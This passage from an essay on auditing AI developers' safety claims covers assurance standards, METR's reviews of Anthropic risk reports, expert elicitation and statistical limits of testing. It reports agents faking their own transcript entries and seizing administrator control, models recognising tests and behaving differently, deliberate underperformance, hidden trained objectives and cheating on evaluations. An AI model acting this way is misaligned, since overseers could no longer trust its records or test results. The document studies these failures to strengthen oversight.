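The investigators had to take other things on trust. They could not run the main model involved in the attack, an internal research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that this was untrue. OpenAI also chose 26 June as the start of the investigation period, saying that this was when a model first gained administrator access to the software store behind the message board.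 The agreed scope did not include checking this.

OpenAI might also have been honestly mistaken. Some agents had learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, so that they showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though all the cases they saw were small tests. OpenAI also reported that by 19 July, the day before it copied the message board, agents had gained administrator control over computers running the software store. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board's contents but could not rule it out.

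ISAE 3000 requires auditors to consider whether the people who make a representation can be expected to be well informed. A manager's sincere statement that the records are complete is weaker evidence if an AI model may have changed them without anyone noticing.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That meant trusting a product of the company under investigation, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

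### Penalties and signatures

A statement carries more weight if the person making it could be punished for a false one. In the UK, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a company's auditor materially false information can face up to two years in prison. Directors must also state that they know of no relevant information that the auditor lacks, and that they have taken the steps they should have to find out. The second part makes it harder for a director to stay ignorant of a problem and then truthfully deny knowing about it. These rules apply to audits of company accounts, so they would not cover Larkfield's answers about Lark.

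California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is closer to Larkfield's case. It prohibits developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. If Larkfield were that large and had hidden a run in which Lark passed the threshold, its claim to have followed its framework could break this rule. The rule's wording is not limited to published statements, so a false answer to an auditor could arguably break it too.

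The deterrent is fairly weak. The law exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. The penalty also falls on the company, so the manager who signed a false answer might pay nothing.

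Named signatories would help somewhat. The IAASB expects representations to come from senior management or the board, but Larkfield's chief executive probably doesn't know how many prompts the testing team tried. The head of testing could sign the answer on elicitation, and the head of training could sign the answer on training data. The chief executive would sign the statement that the auditor has received everything relevant. Each should explain what they did to find out. The auditor would then know whom to question and could ask for the records each signatory consulted.

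### Employees as a source of evidence

An engineer who ran the tests may remember a run that the head of testing never heard about. The auditor should therefore choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present. The most useful questions have answers the auditor can check against a record, such as "Which run gave Lark its highest score?" rather than "Did you report every run?" If an engineer and a signed representation disagree, the auditor must work out what further evidence would settle the matter.

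Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to answer. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how uncertain their position can be. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, covers the company's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The three alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information.

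Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post that appears in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any.

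OpenAI's fuller statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had discussed in their open letter. The company did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, and that it remained committed to bringing in outside assessors. Outsiders do not have enough evidence from these public statements to decide between the two accounts.

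On either account, employees who deal with an auditor have good reason to want written rules about what they may say. The researchers warned that their dismissal was already having a chilling effect on former colleagues. An auditor learns less from an absence of complaints when staff are nervous than when they know they are protected.

SB 53 offers only part of that protection. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations of the law. But it protects only reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to an outside auditor, so an engineer who told Larkfield's auditor about a hidden run would have to look for protection in other laws or in a contract.

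Larkfield's contract with the auditor could list the subjects that staff may discuss, including confidential ones, and prohibit retaliation for honest answers about them. It could also require Larkfield to disclose, before the auditor signs the opinion, whether it has dismissed or reassigned anyone the auditor interviewed. Larkfield might have a good reason for a dismissal, but the auditor would want to hear the employee's account as well.

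## What can expert judgement add?

Larkfield's engineers can tell the auditor how many tests they ran, but the auditor can't determine from interviews or logs whether 50% was a sensible threshold. That takes judgement. Larkfield's statement relies on judgements that these 200 tasks represent hacking and that extra safeguards become necessary at 50%. Reviewers also have to decide which of Lark's odder solutions count as cheating. The largest judgement is concluding from Lark's 31% score that it is safe to release.

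Few auditors are qualified to make these judgements themselves, so they have to rely on people who are.

### The developer's expert and the auditor's expert

ISAE 3000 has separate rules for the developer's expert and the auditor's expert. The developer's expert is a specialist, either an employee or a consultant, who helped Larkfield prepare its statement. The auditor's expert is a specialist whom the auditor brings in to help gather evidence.

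Before relying on the developer's expert, the auditor must evaluate that person's competence, capabilities and objectivity, understand the work, and decide whether it is appropriate as evidence. The work needs more checking when the statement depends on it more heavily. If a consultant recommended the 50% threshold, the auditor would want to see the recommendation and the data it was based on, and to know whether the consultant hoped for more business from Larkfield.

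The auditor must evaluate the same qualities in its own expert, and must ask an outside expert about any interests or relationships that could threaten objectivity. The auditor must also understand the field well enough to agree on the scope of the work and evaluate whether the result is adequate. Using an expert does not reduce the auditor's responsibility for the conclusion, so the auditor can't pass on the expert's answer without following the reasoning behind it.

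Objective experts are hard to find in AI safety because the field is small and outside experts often depend on developers for access. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, which removed one source of pressure, but it still needed Anthropic's permission to test the model before release.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the clearest example so far of outside experts judging a developer's whole safety argument. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made something close to a safety case for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that the risk of the models autonomously taking harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe was very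 low but not fully negligible.

The main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The researchers also examined nine routes to sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read an unredacted draft and asked for further evidence. It rated each claim on whether the evidence was clear, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. METR agreed that the overall risk was low and that none of the nine routes contributed much to it, but only "mostly" agreed with the second and third main claims. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not plan a deception without some sign of it in its written reasoning. METR thought hiding a bad motive might be simple enough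 to do without writing anything down, particularly if training had discouraged the model from writing such things. For the same reason, METR doubted that Anthropic could rule out evaluation awareness, in which the model can tell it is being tested and may behave differently.

The review also improved the report. METR raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor issues in the final version. Anthropic first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its argument.

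In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". This time, however, they were "uncertain" about a central claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. They expected the model to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios. They had also seen it misbehave elsewhere, including in 19 runs where it cheated on METR's tasks. METR had found 5 such runs for its predecessor, but had not checked the two models in the same way.

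METR (2026) added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but an auditor giving an opinion before release, when customers and regulators most need one, would not have had it.

The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covers a different danger, that AI could automate scientific research and so speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own test results and because there were no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of research after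 months of public use.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but rejected the claim that the report showed this. These are separate claims, so Larkfield's auditor would have to decide at the outset which one the opinion covers.

Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR was free to say publicly that it was carrying them out, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. In future, METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions. An auditor faces a harder problem because "very low" has no number attached. One reader may take it to mean a chance of one in a hundred, while another may take it to mean one in a million, and no later event short of a catastrophe would show who was closer.

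### Adding up the parts of a safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, looks more like a formal safety case, with eight numbered claims about misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Four subclaims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" in two of the subclaims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

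Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose the initial probability of hidden misalignment is 50%, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. Four independent pieces would reduce the probability of misalignment to about 1.2%. If all four depended on one shared assumption, such as that the models had not recognised the tests, they would count as little more than one piece, and the probability would be about 25%. An auditor's expert should therefore look for shared assumptions as well as check each subclaim. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which an auditor could hardly treat as objective.

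### The finding on research speed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that the company's internal measures found no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Such a doubling could bring dangerous capabilities before the safeguards for them are ready.

This finding rests partly on measurement and partly on judgement. Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into an index, and anyone with the scores can calculate how fast the index is rising. But someone has to choose the earlier period to compare with, decide whether unreleased models count, and say how long a speed-up must last to be "sustained". Estimating how much of the speed-up AI caused is the hardest part, because the company cannot rerun the year without its models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that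 the system card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, so the finding did not mean that nothing had changed.

Anthropic also reported that external testing was consistent with its finding. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and gave the model five tasks. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. It did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Calling this work "consistent with" the finding is fair only if readers do not take that to mean METR confirmed it.

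On 5 November METR published a much deeper investigation, for which Anthropic had given it internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the increase in the index alone at 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

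These figures do not clearly contradict the September finding. If the pace doubled, AI's 80% share of the increase amounts to an acceleration of 1.8 times, just under the threshold. Applying the same share to the ends of METR's range gives 1.24 and 2.6 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Someone who put AI's share at 60% could disagree based on the same index.

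The speed-up figure also depended on which models were included. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-times speed-up in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. An auditor could check that arithmetic in an afternoon, but the 80% would still be an expert's estimate.

Outsiders cannot check much of the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors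 how to go faster. An auditor bound by confidentiality could at least examine the redacted evidence and report whether it supported the range.

### What makes a judgement auditable

Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 shows how easily a judgement can become impossible to audit. Because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, the company relied mainly on the views of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

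METR found other problems with the survey. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same if every employee had thought the chance was 40%. Anthropic told employees at the start that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work. The later investigation gives some reason to share that doubt. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence about the whole company's speed.

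A survey of 16 people would have been weak evidence even if it had been done perfectly. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees thought the model met the threshold, up to 17% of all staff could still have thought so, at 95% confidence.

Better records would solve some of these problems. If experts write down their reasons and what would change their minds before they see the results, an auditor can check whether they kept to what they wrote. METR similarly asked Anthropic for claims that a test could prove false, such as how complex a task the model must be able to manage before it could carry out sabotage. Experts should also give their first estimates separately, so that they don't all adopt a senior colleague's view, and they should give ranges. METR suggested that future surveys add a "below 1%" answer or let people enter any percentage.

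Researchers have developed several methods that build in these safeguards. One is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Larkfield could use it to ask how likely it is that, within a year of the release of a model that scores 50%, someone uses the model in an attack that causes more than $100 million of damage.

1. A coordinator writes a question that will have a definite answer by a fixed date, recruits experts from different backgrounds, and gives them all the same evidence.
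2. Each expert privately records a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and a best guess, with reasons.
3. The coordinator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The experts discuss where they differ, mainly to share evidence and to find out whether they read the question differently. They do not have to agree.
4. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
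5. The coordinator combines the estimates by a rule chosen in advance and keeps the individual answers.

Suppose five experts end with best guesses of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 24%. The average is 7% and the median is 3%. If Larkfield could choose between the two after seeing the guesses, it would have an obvious reason to prefer the median, so the auditor should check when Larkfield decided which to use. The auditor should also read the reasons of the expert who said 24%, who may have misunderstood the question or may know something the others don't.

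In the largest published exercise of this kind on AI risk, months of argument did little to bring careful people closer to agreement. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 80 experts, including specialists in AI, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Participants forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

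AI researchers disagree among themselves as well. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

If a safety framework required the chance of extinction to be below 1%, a panel of superforecasters would pass the model and a panel of AI experts would fail it. The choice of panel is therefore itself a material judgement, and an auditor would have to examine it as closely as the estimates.

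### Scoring experts against outcomes

An auditor can also ask how often an expert has been right. Experts are well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The evidence on experts' AI forecasts is not very reassuring. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts on the future of AI, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

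The research-speed finding supports the same conclusion. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate was 2 times. This is only one case, and because METR's range starts at 1.3, Greenblatt may still prove nearly right.

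Underestimating progress is more worrying for a safety threshold than overestimating it. If Larkfield's experts expect slow progress, they may schedule the next cyber test after Lark's successor has already passed 50%. The auditor should not simply double their forecasts, since experts who underestimate progress on benchmarks may overestimate how soon it leads to real attacks. It would be better to have the panel also answer questions that resolve within a few months, such as what the next version of Lark will score, and publish the results. These would show whether the experts can forecast capabilities, but would be weak evidence of whether they can forecast catastrophes.

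### Does the auditor certify only a process?

A critic could say that an auditor who relies on experts certifies only that qualified people followed a sensible procedure. Readers would learn that a panel met, but not whether Lark is safe. Power makes the same complaint about audits of management systems.

A radiologist's reading of a scan is informative because doctors can compare scans with what surgeons later find, and other people have measured how often radiologists are right. Drivers can trust a new bridge that an engineer approved because engineers test materials until they break and investigate collapses. Relying on expert judgement of AI safety is usually defended by comparison with medicine and engineering, but nobody has measured how often experts are right when they judge whether an AI model is safe to release.

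Engineers can also go wrong when they have little feedback. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway.

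METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 rested partly on a similar record that covered only weeks. METR disclosed this, so readers can give that confidence less weight, and they would have had some reason to. In July 2026 Anthropic still assessed the alignment risk from its newest model, Claude Opus 5, as very low. In August it raised its overall assessment to low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations.

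The critic is therefore mostly right about the safety claim, at least until experts have a record that someone can score. The objection is weaker for narrower questions. A security specialist can compare Larkfield's tasks with real attacks. Experts can also find faults in an argument, as METR did with the staff survey. Larkfield's auditor should usually give more weight to a fault the expert finds than to the expert's agreement, because others can check the fault.

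## What can be said about quantities nobody can observe?

Nobody will ever be able to look up the right answers to much of what readers want to know about Lark, which makes experts harder to score. An insurer would like to know the most damage a skilled attacker could do with Lark, but Larkfield can only report what Lark did in the tests its staff thought of running.

Five unobservable quantities come up repeatedly in claims about AI safety. Evaluators measure an observable stand-in for each, which is informative only if a further assumption holds. An auditor can usually check the stand-in but has much less evidence about the assumption.

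| Quantity | Observable stand-in | Assumption that links the two | What an auditor could attest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lark's highest capability | The best score after a stated amount of elicitation | Nobody will find a much better method | The score, the methods Larkfield tried and what each one added |
| Lark's behaviour when it does not detect a test | Its behaviour in realistic tests | Lark behaves the same way in real use | The rate of bad behaviour under each test condition |
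| The rate of rare harmful acts | The number of harmful acts in a set of trials | The trials resemble real use | An upper limit on the rate, for trials of that kind |
| The extra harm a person could do with Lark's help | The difference in success between people with and without Lark | The participants and tasks resemble real attackers and attacks | The difference and its interval, for those participants and tasks |
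| Future harm | Forecasts and records of past incidents | Future attackers, defences and models resemble the ones the forecasters had in mind | How the forecasters reached their figure, and how their earlier forecasts turned out |

### How accountants audit an estimate

Accountants face a milder version of this problem. A bank, for example, has to report how much it expects to lose on its loans before most of the losses happen. ISA 540 (Revised), the IAASB's 2018 auditing standard, applies when a company must report an amount it cannot directly observe. The Philippines adopted it in full as AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*.

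The auditor has to show only that the estimate is reasonable, not that it is correct. "Reasonable" means that the company properly applied the accounting rules on choosing a method, selecting a figure and disclosing the uncertainty. The auditor must use at least one of three approaches.

Suppose a bank has lent £100 million and expects to lose £2 million of it. The auditor can test how the bank reached that figure by checking whether the method suits the loans, the data are reliable and the assumptions are consistent with each other. The auditor also looks for bias. If the bank estimated a plausible range for each assumption and always picked the most flattering end, that pattern is a warning sign even if each choice is defensible by itself.

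Alternatively, the auditor can build an independent estimate. Using a different model, the auditor might conclude that any loss between £1.6 million and £2.5 million would be reasonable. The range must include only amounts that the evidence supports, although in practice the auditor will probably test only the two ends.

The auditor can also look at later events. If a company values its remaining stock of a discontinued product at £50,000 and sells all of it for £48,000 before the auditor signs the report, the sale may be all the evidence the auditor needs. Auditors must also review how earlier estimates turned out, because a company that was far too optimistic last year may be too optimistic again.

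An AI auditor can use some version of each approach. Testing the method transfers most easily. Suppose Larkfield allowed Lark one attempt at each task, basic tools and a small computing budget. Each choice might be defensible, but all three lower the score. A second evaluator can also produce an independent range, at least for quantities that a test can measure.

Later events help much less. ISA 540 states that they are unlikely to provide enough evidence when the relevant conditions develop over a long period, and that some estimates never have an outcome the auditor can use. Both problems are common in AI safety. A bank also has records of thousands of past loans, while Larkfield may have released only two or three models before Lark, all of them weaker.

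Auditors already give opinions on insurance liabilities, which can be extremely uncertain, and they could use the same procedures for AI. But an insurer's estimate is "reasonable" under accounting rules that someone else wrote, and these may prescribe a method or specify which point in a range to report. Larkfield has no such rules for estimating Lark's highest capability, so an auditor who borrowed the three approaches would know how to test its estimate but not what would make it acceptable.

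### Highest capability and the limits of elicitation

Lark's highest capability is the best performance anyone could get from it by any method. Tests can only set a lower limit on this, because an untried method may always do better.

Evaluators often look instead for a plateau, where more attempts barely raise the score. With the invented figures used earlier, Lark scores 31% with one attempt at each task, 42% with two, 49% with four and 52% with ten. A hundred attempts would add almost nothing. If Larkfield claimed to have found Lark's limit, the claim would hold only for the harness it used. A different harness might let Lark solve some of the 96 tasks it has never solved, just as changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

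An auditor could attest to the scores at each number of attempts, the methods Larkfield tried, and how much staff time and computing power it used. Readers would at least see that Lark stays just under the 50% threshold with four attempts and crosses it with ten. The auditor could also compare Larkfield's effort with what a well-funded attacker might put in. If Larkfield worked for two days and an attacker could work for six months, the assumption that nobody will find a better method is weak.

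A model might also deliberately perform worse than it can. More attempts or better prompts might not reveal this, and an auditor could not rule it out from the scores alone.

### Whether the tasks measure the right thing

Even if Larkfield could find the highest score Lark could get on the 200 tasks, it would still have to show that the tasks measure hacking ability (construct validity).

Published benchmarks have a fairly poor record of showing that they measure what they claim to. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.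 Just over half of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

The reviewers' judgements were somewhat uncertain, since two reviewers assessing the same papers agreed only moderately. Most of these benchmarks came from academic research rather than developers' own safety tests, which may be better or worse.

Another way to check construct validity is to compare tests with each other. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in roughly the same order, and a test of something different should rank them differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of which were about safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Capability benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often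 agreed as closely as two benchmarks for the same ability.

One of the benchmarks, BBQ-accuracy, tests for social bias. Its rankings of models matched those of reasoning tests more closely than those of other bias tests, so a good score may show mainly that the model reasons well. Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark developers report when they release a commercial model.

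Weak agreement does not prove that a test is bad, because two researchers may define "safety" differently and each measure their own version correctly. The study also left out tests that take more than one exchange with the model, so it covered nothing like Larkfield's cyber tasks. Larkfield's auditor could still use the same method by having an expert rank ten models on Larkfield's tasks, on two independent hacking tests and on a test of something unrelated, such as medical knowledge. If Larkfield's rankings matched those from the medical test as closely as they matched those from the hacking tests, the 200 tasks would probably be measuring general ability.

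### Behaviour when the model does not detect a test

Larkfield could try to address evaluation awareness by making its tests more realistic, but it would then have to show that Lark could not distinguish them from real use.

In a joint project published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how reasoning about being in a test affected how often OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. They could edit the model's written reasoning, which let them remove or insert passages about being in a test. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed such passages and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted them.

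An auditor could treat 13% and 24% as a range, as an accountant would for an estimate, but 24% would not be a safe upper limit. The researchers could remove only the awareness that o3 had put into words, and a model may detect a test without writing about it. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness in the written reasoning, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed most of the awareness.

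Using a newer technique that translates a model's internal activity into text, Anthropic found signs of test awareness 16% of the time, even though the model had never mentioned being tested. Nobody has an independent record of when a model recognised a test, so an auditor cannot directly check how accurate either technique is.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume that awareness is always present and materially affects any test run without deeper access to the model. This is a sensible working assumption, although the evidence does not show that it is true of every test. Apollo evaluates models for developers, so it stands to benefit from wider access. Still, the o3 experiment supports its case, because it required the ability to edit the model's reasoning.

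Larkfield's auditor could attest to how often Lark misbehaved in ordinary tests, how often it misbehaved after evaluators suppressed signs of awareness, and what method they used to suppress them. A large gap between the two rates would be strong evidence against assuming that Lark behaves the same way in real use as in ordinary tests, while a small gap would be weaker evidence for that assumption, because the evaluators might have failed to suppress the awareness itself.

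### Audits of models with planted problems

Researchers can also plant a problem in a model and see whether auditors find it. This gives them a known right answer.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the objective. Because only one team worked without the additional access, the result at most suggests that this access made the difference.

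In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with AI investigators instead of human teams. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another AI model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

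With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied texts, which the target model then continued as raw text, not as an assistant answering a user. Tools for looking inside the model did worse than the best tool, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

Deeper access may still be useful. The successful teams in the earlier study were human and had the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an investigator may use a good tool badly, for instance by failing to separate useful evidence from noise. Their best tool needed the model to continue raw text, which an auditor who can only chat with the model can't ask it to do. A contract that gives Larkfield's auditor "black-box access" should therefore specify what the auditor can do with it.

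No single method was best for everything. When the researchers also gave the investigator summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

The results also depended on how the researchers planted a behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour, and most of this gain disappeared when the model was trained more strongly not to confess. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour a naturally arising problem would resemble.

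These success rates help an auditor decide how much weight to give a clean result. Suppose that one in five models like Lark has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and that an audit finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit would lower the probability that Lark has one from 20% to about 9.5%. With a success rate of 35.5%, the probability would fall only to about 14%.

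Even these figures are generous, because all 56 models had something to find. The experiment therefore could not measure how often the investigator would have flagged a sound model, and a clean result is less reassuring from an auditor who raises many false alarms. An auditor of Lark could first test its team on a mix of sound and altered models, then report both error rates with the opinion.

### Rare harmful acts

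Some failures happen too rarely for a normal test to catch. Suppose Larkfield runs Lark through 300 trials of office work, and Lark never deletes a customer's files without permission. If it did so in 1% of trials, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. (A good approximation for any clean test is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

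This is not very reassuring for a popular product. If Lark's true rate were 1 in 10,000, Larkfield would see no deletions in 300 trials 97% of the time, but a million uses would produce about 100. Larkfield would need about 30,000 clean trials to lower the upper limit to 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million to lower it to 1 in a million.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose Lark deletes files only during long, unsupervised jobs. These make up 1% of its work, and it deletes files in 1 in 100 of them, so its overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If Larkfield tested only short tasks, it would see no deletions in 30,000 trials, or even 3 million. If it ran 300 trials on long, unsupervised jobs, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

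An auditor should compare the trials with records of how customers use Lark's predecessor, and ask where a harmful act is most likely. Running a thousand more trials that don't reflect this use would narrow the interval without making the estimate more accurate.

Two further checks are simpler. The trials should be independent, because 300 runs of the same ten scenarios are much less informative than 300 different scenarios. The grader must also recognise harmful acts. If it catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles to about 2%. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because it biases every trial in the same direction if Lark behaves better whenever it detects a test.

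Evidence from after the release can help more here than with the other quantities. Reviewers could check 30,000 randomly chosen real uses, with suitable privacy protections. If they found no deletions, the limit of 1 in 10,000 would apply to real use instead of a test. However, they would get this evidence only after customers had been exposed to the risk, and it would cover only the version those customers used.

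Before the release, the auditor could check how the estimate for Lark's predecessor turned out, as ISA 540 requires for earlier accounting estimates. If Larkfield had estimated a rate below 1 in 10,000 and monitoring later found 1 in 2,000, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the new estimate. The standard warns against using such a review to condemn judgements that were appropriate given what the company knew at the time. But Larkfield would now know about the earlier error, so it should be able to explain what it has changed.

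### The extra harm a person could do

The danger of a model's help depends on what the person could have done without it. Nobody can observe the same person attempting a task for the first time both with and without the model. In a human uplift study, researchers instead randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups' results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public study of this kind on dangerous biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading AI models with safety filters turned off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

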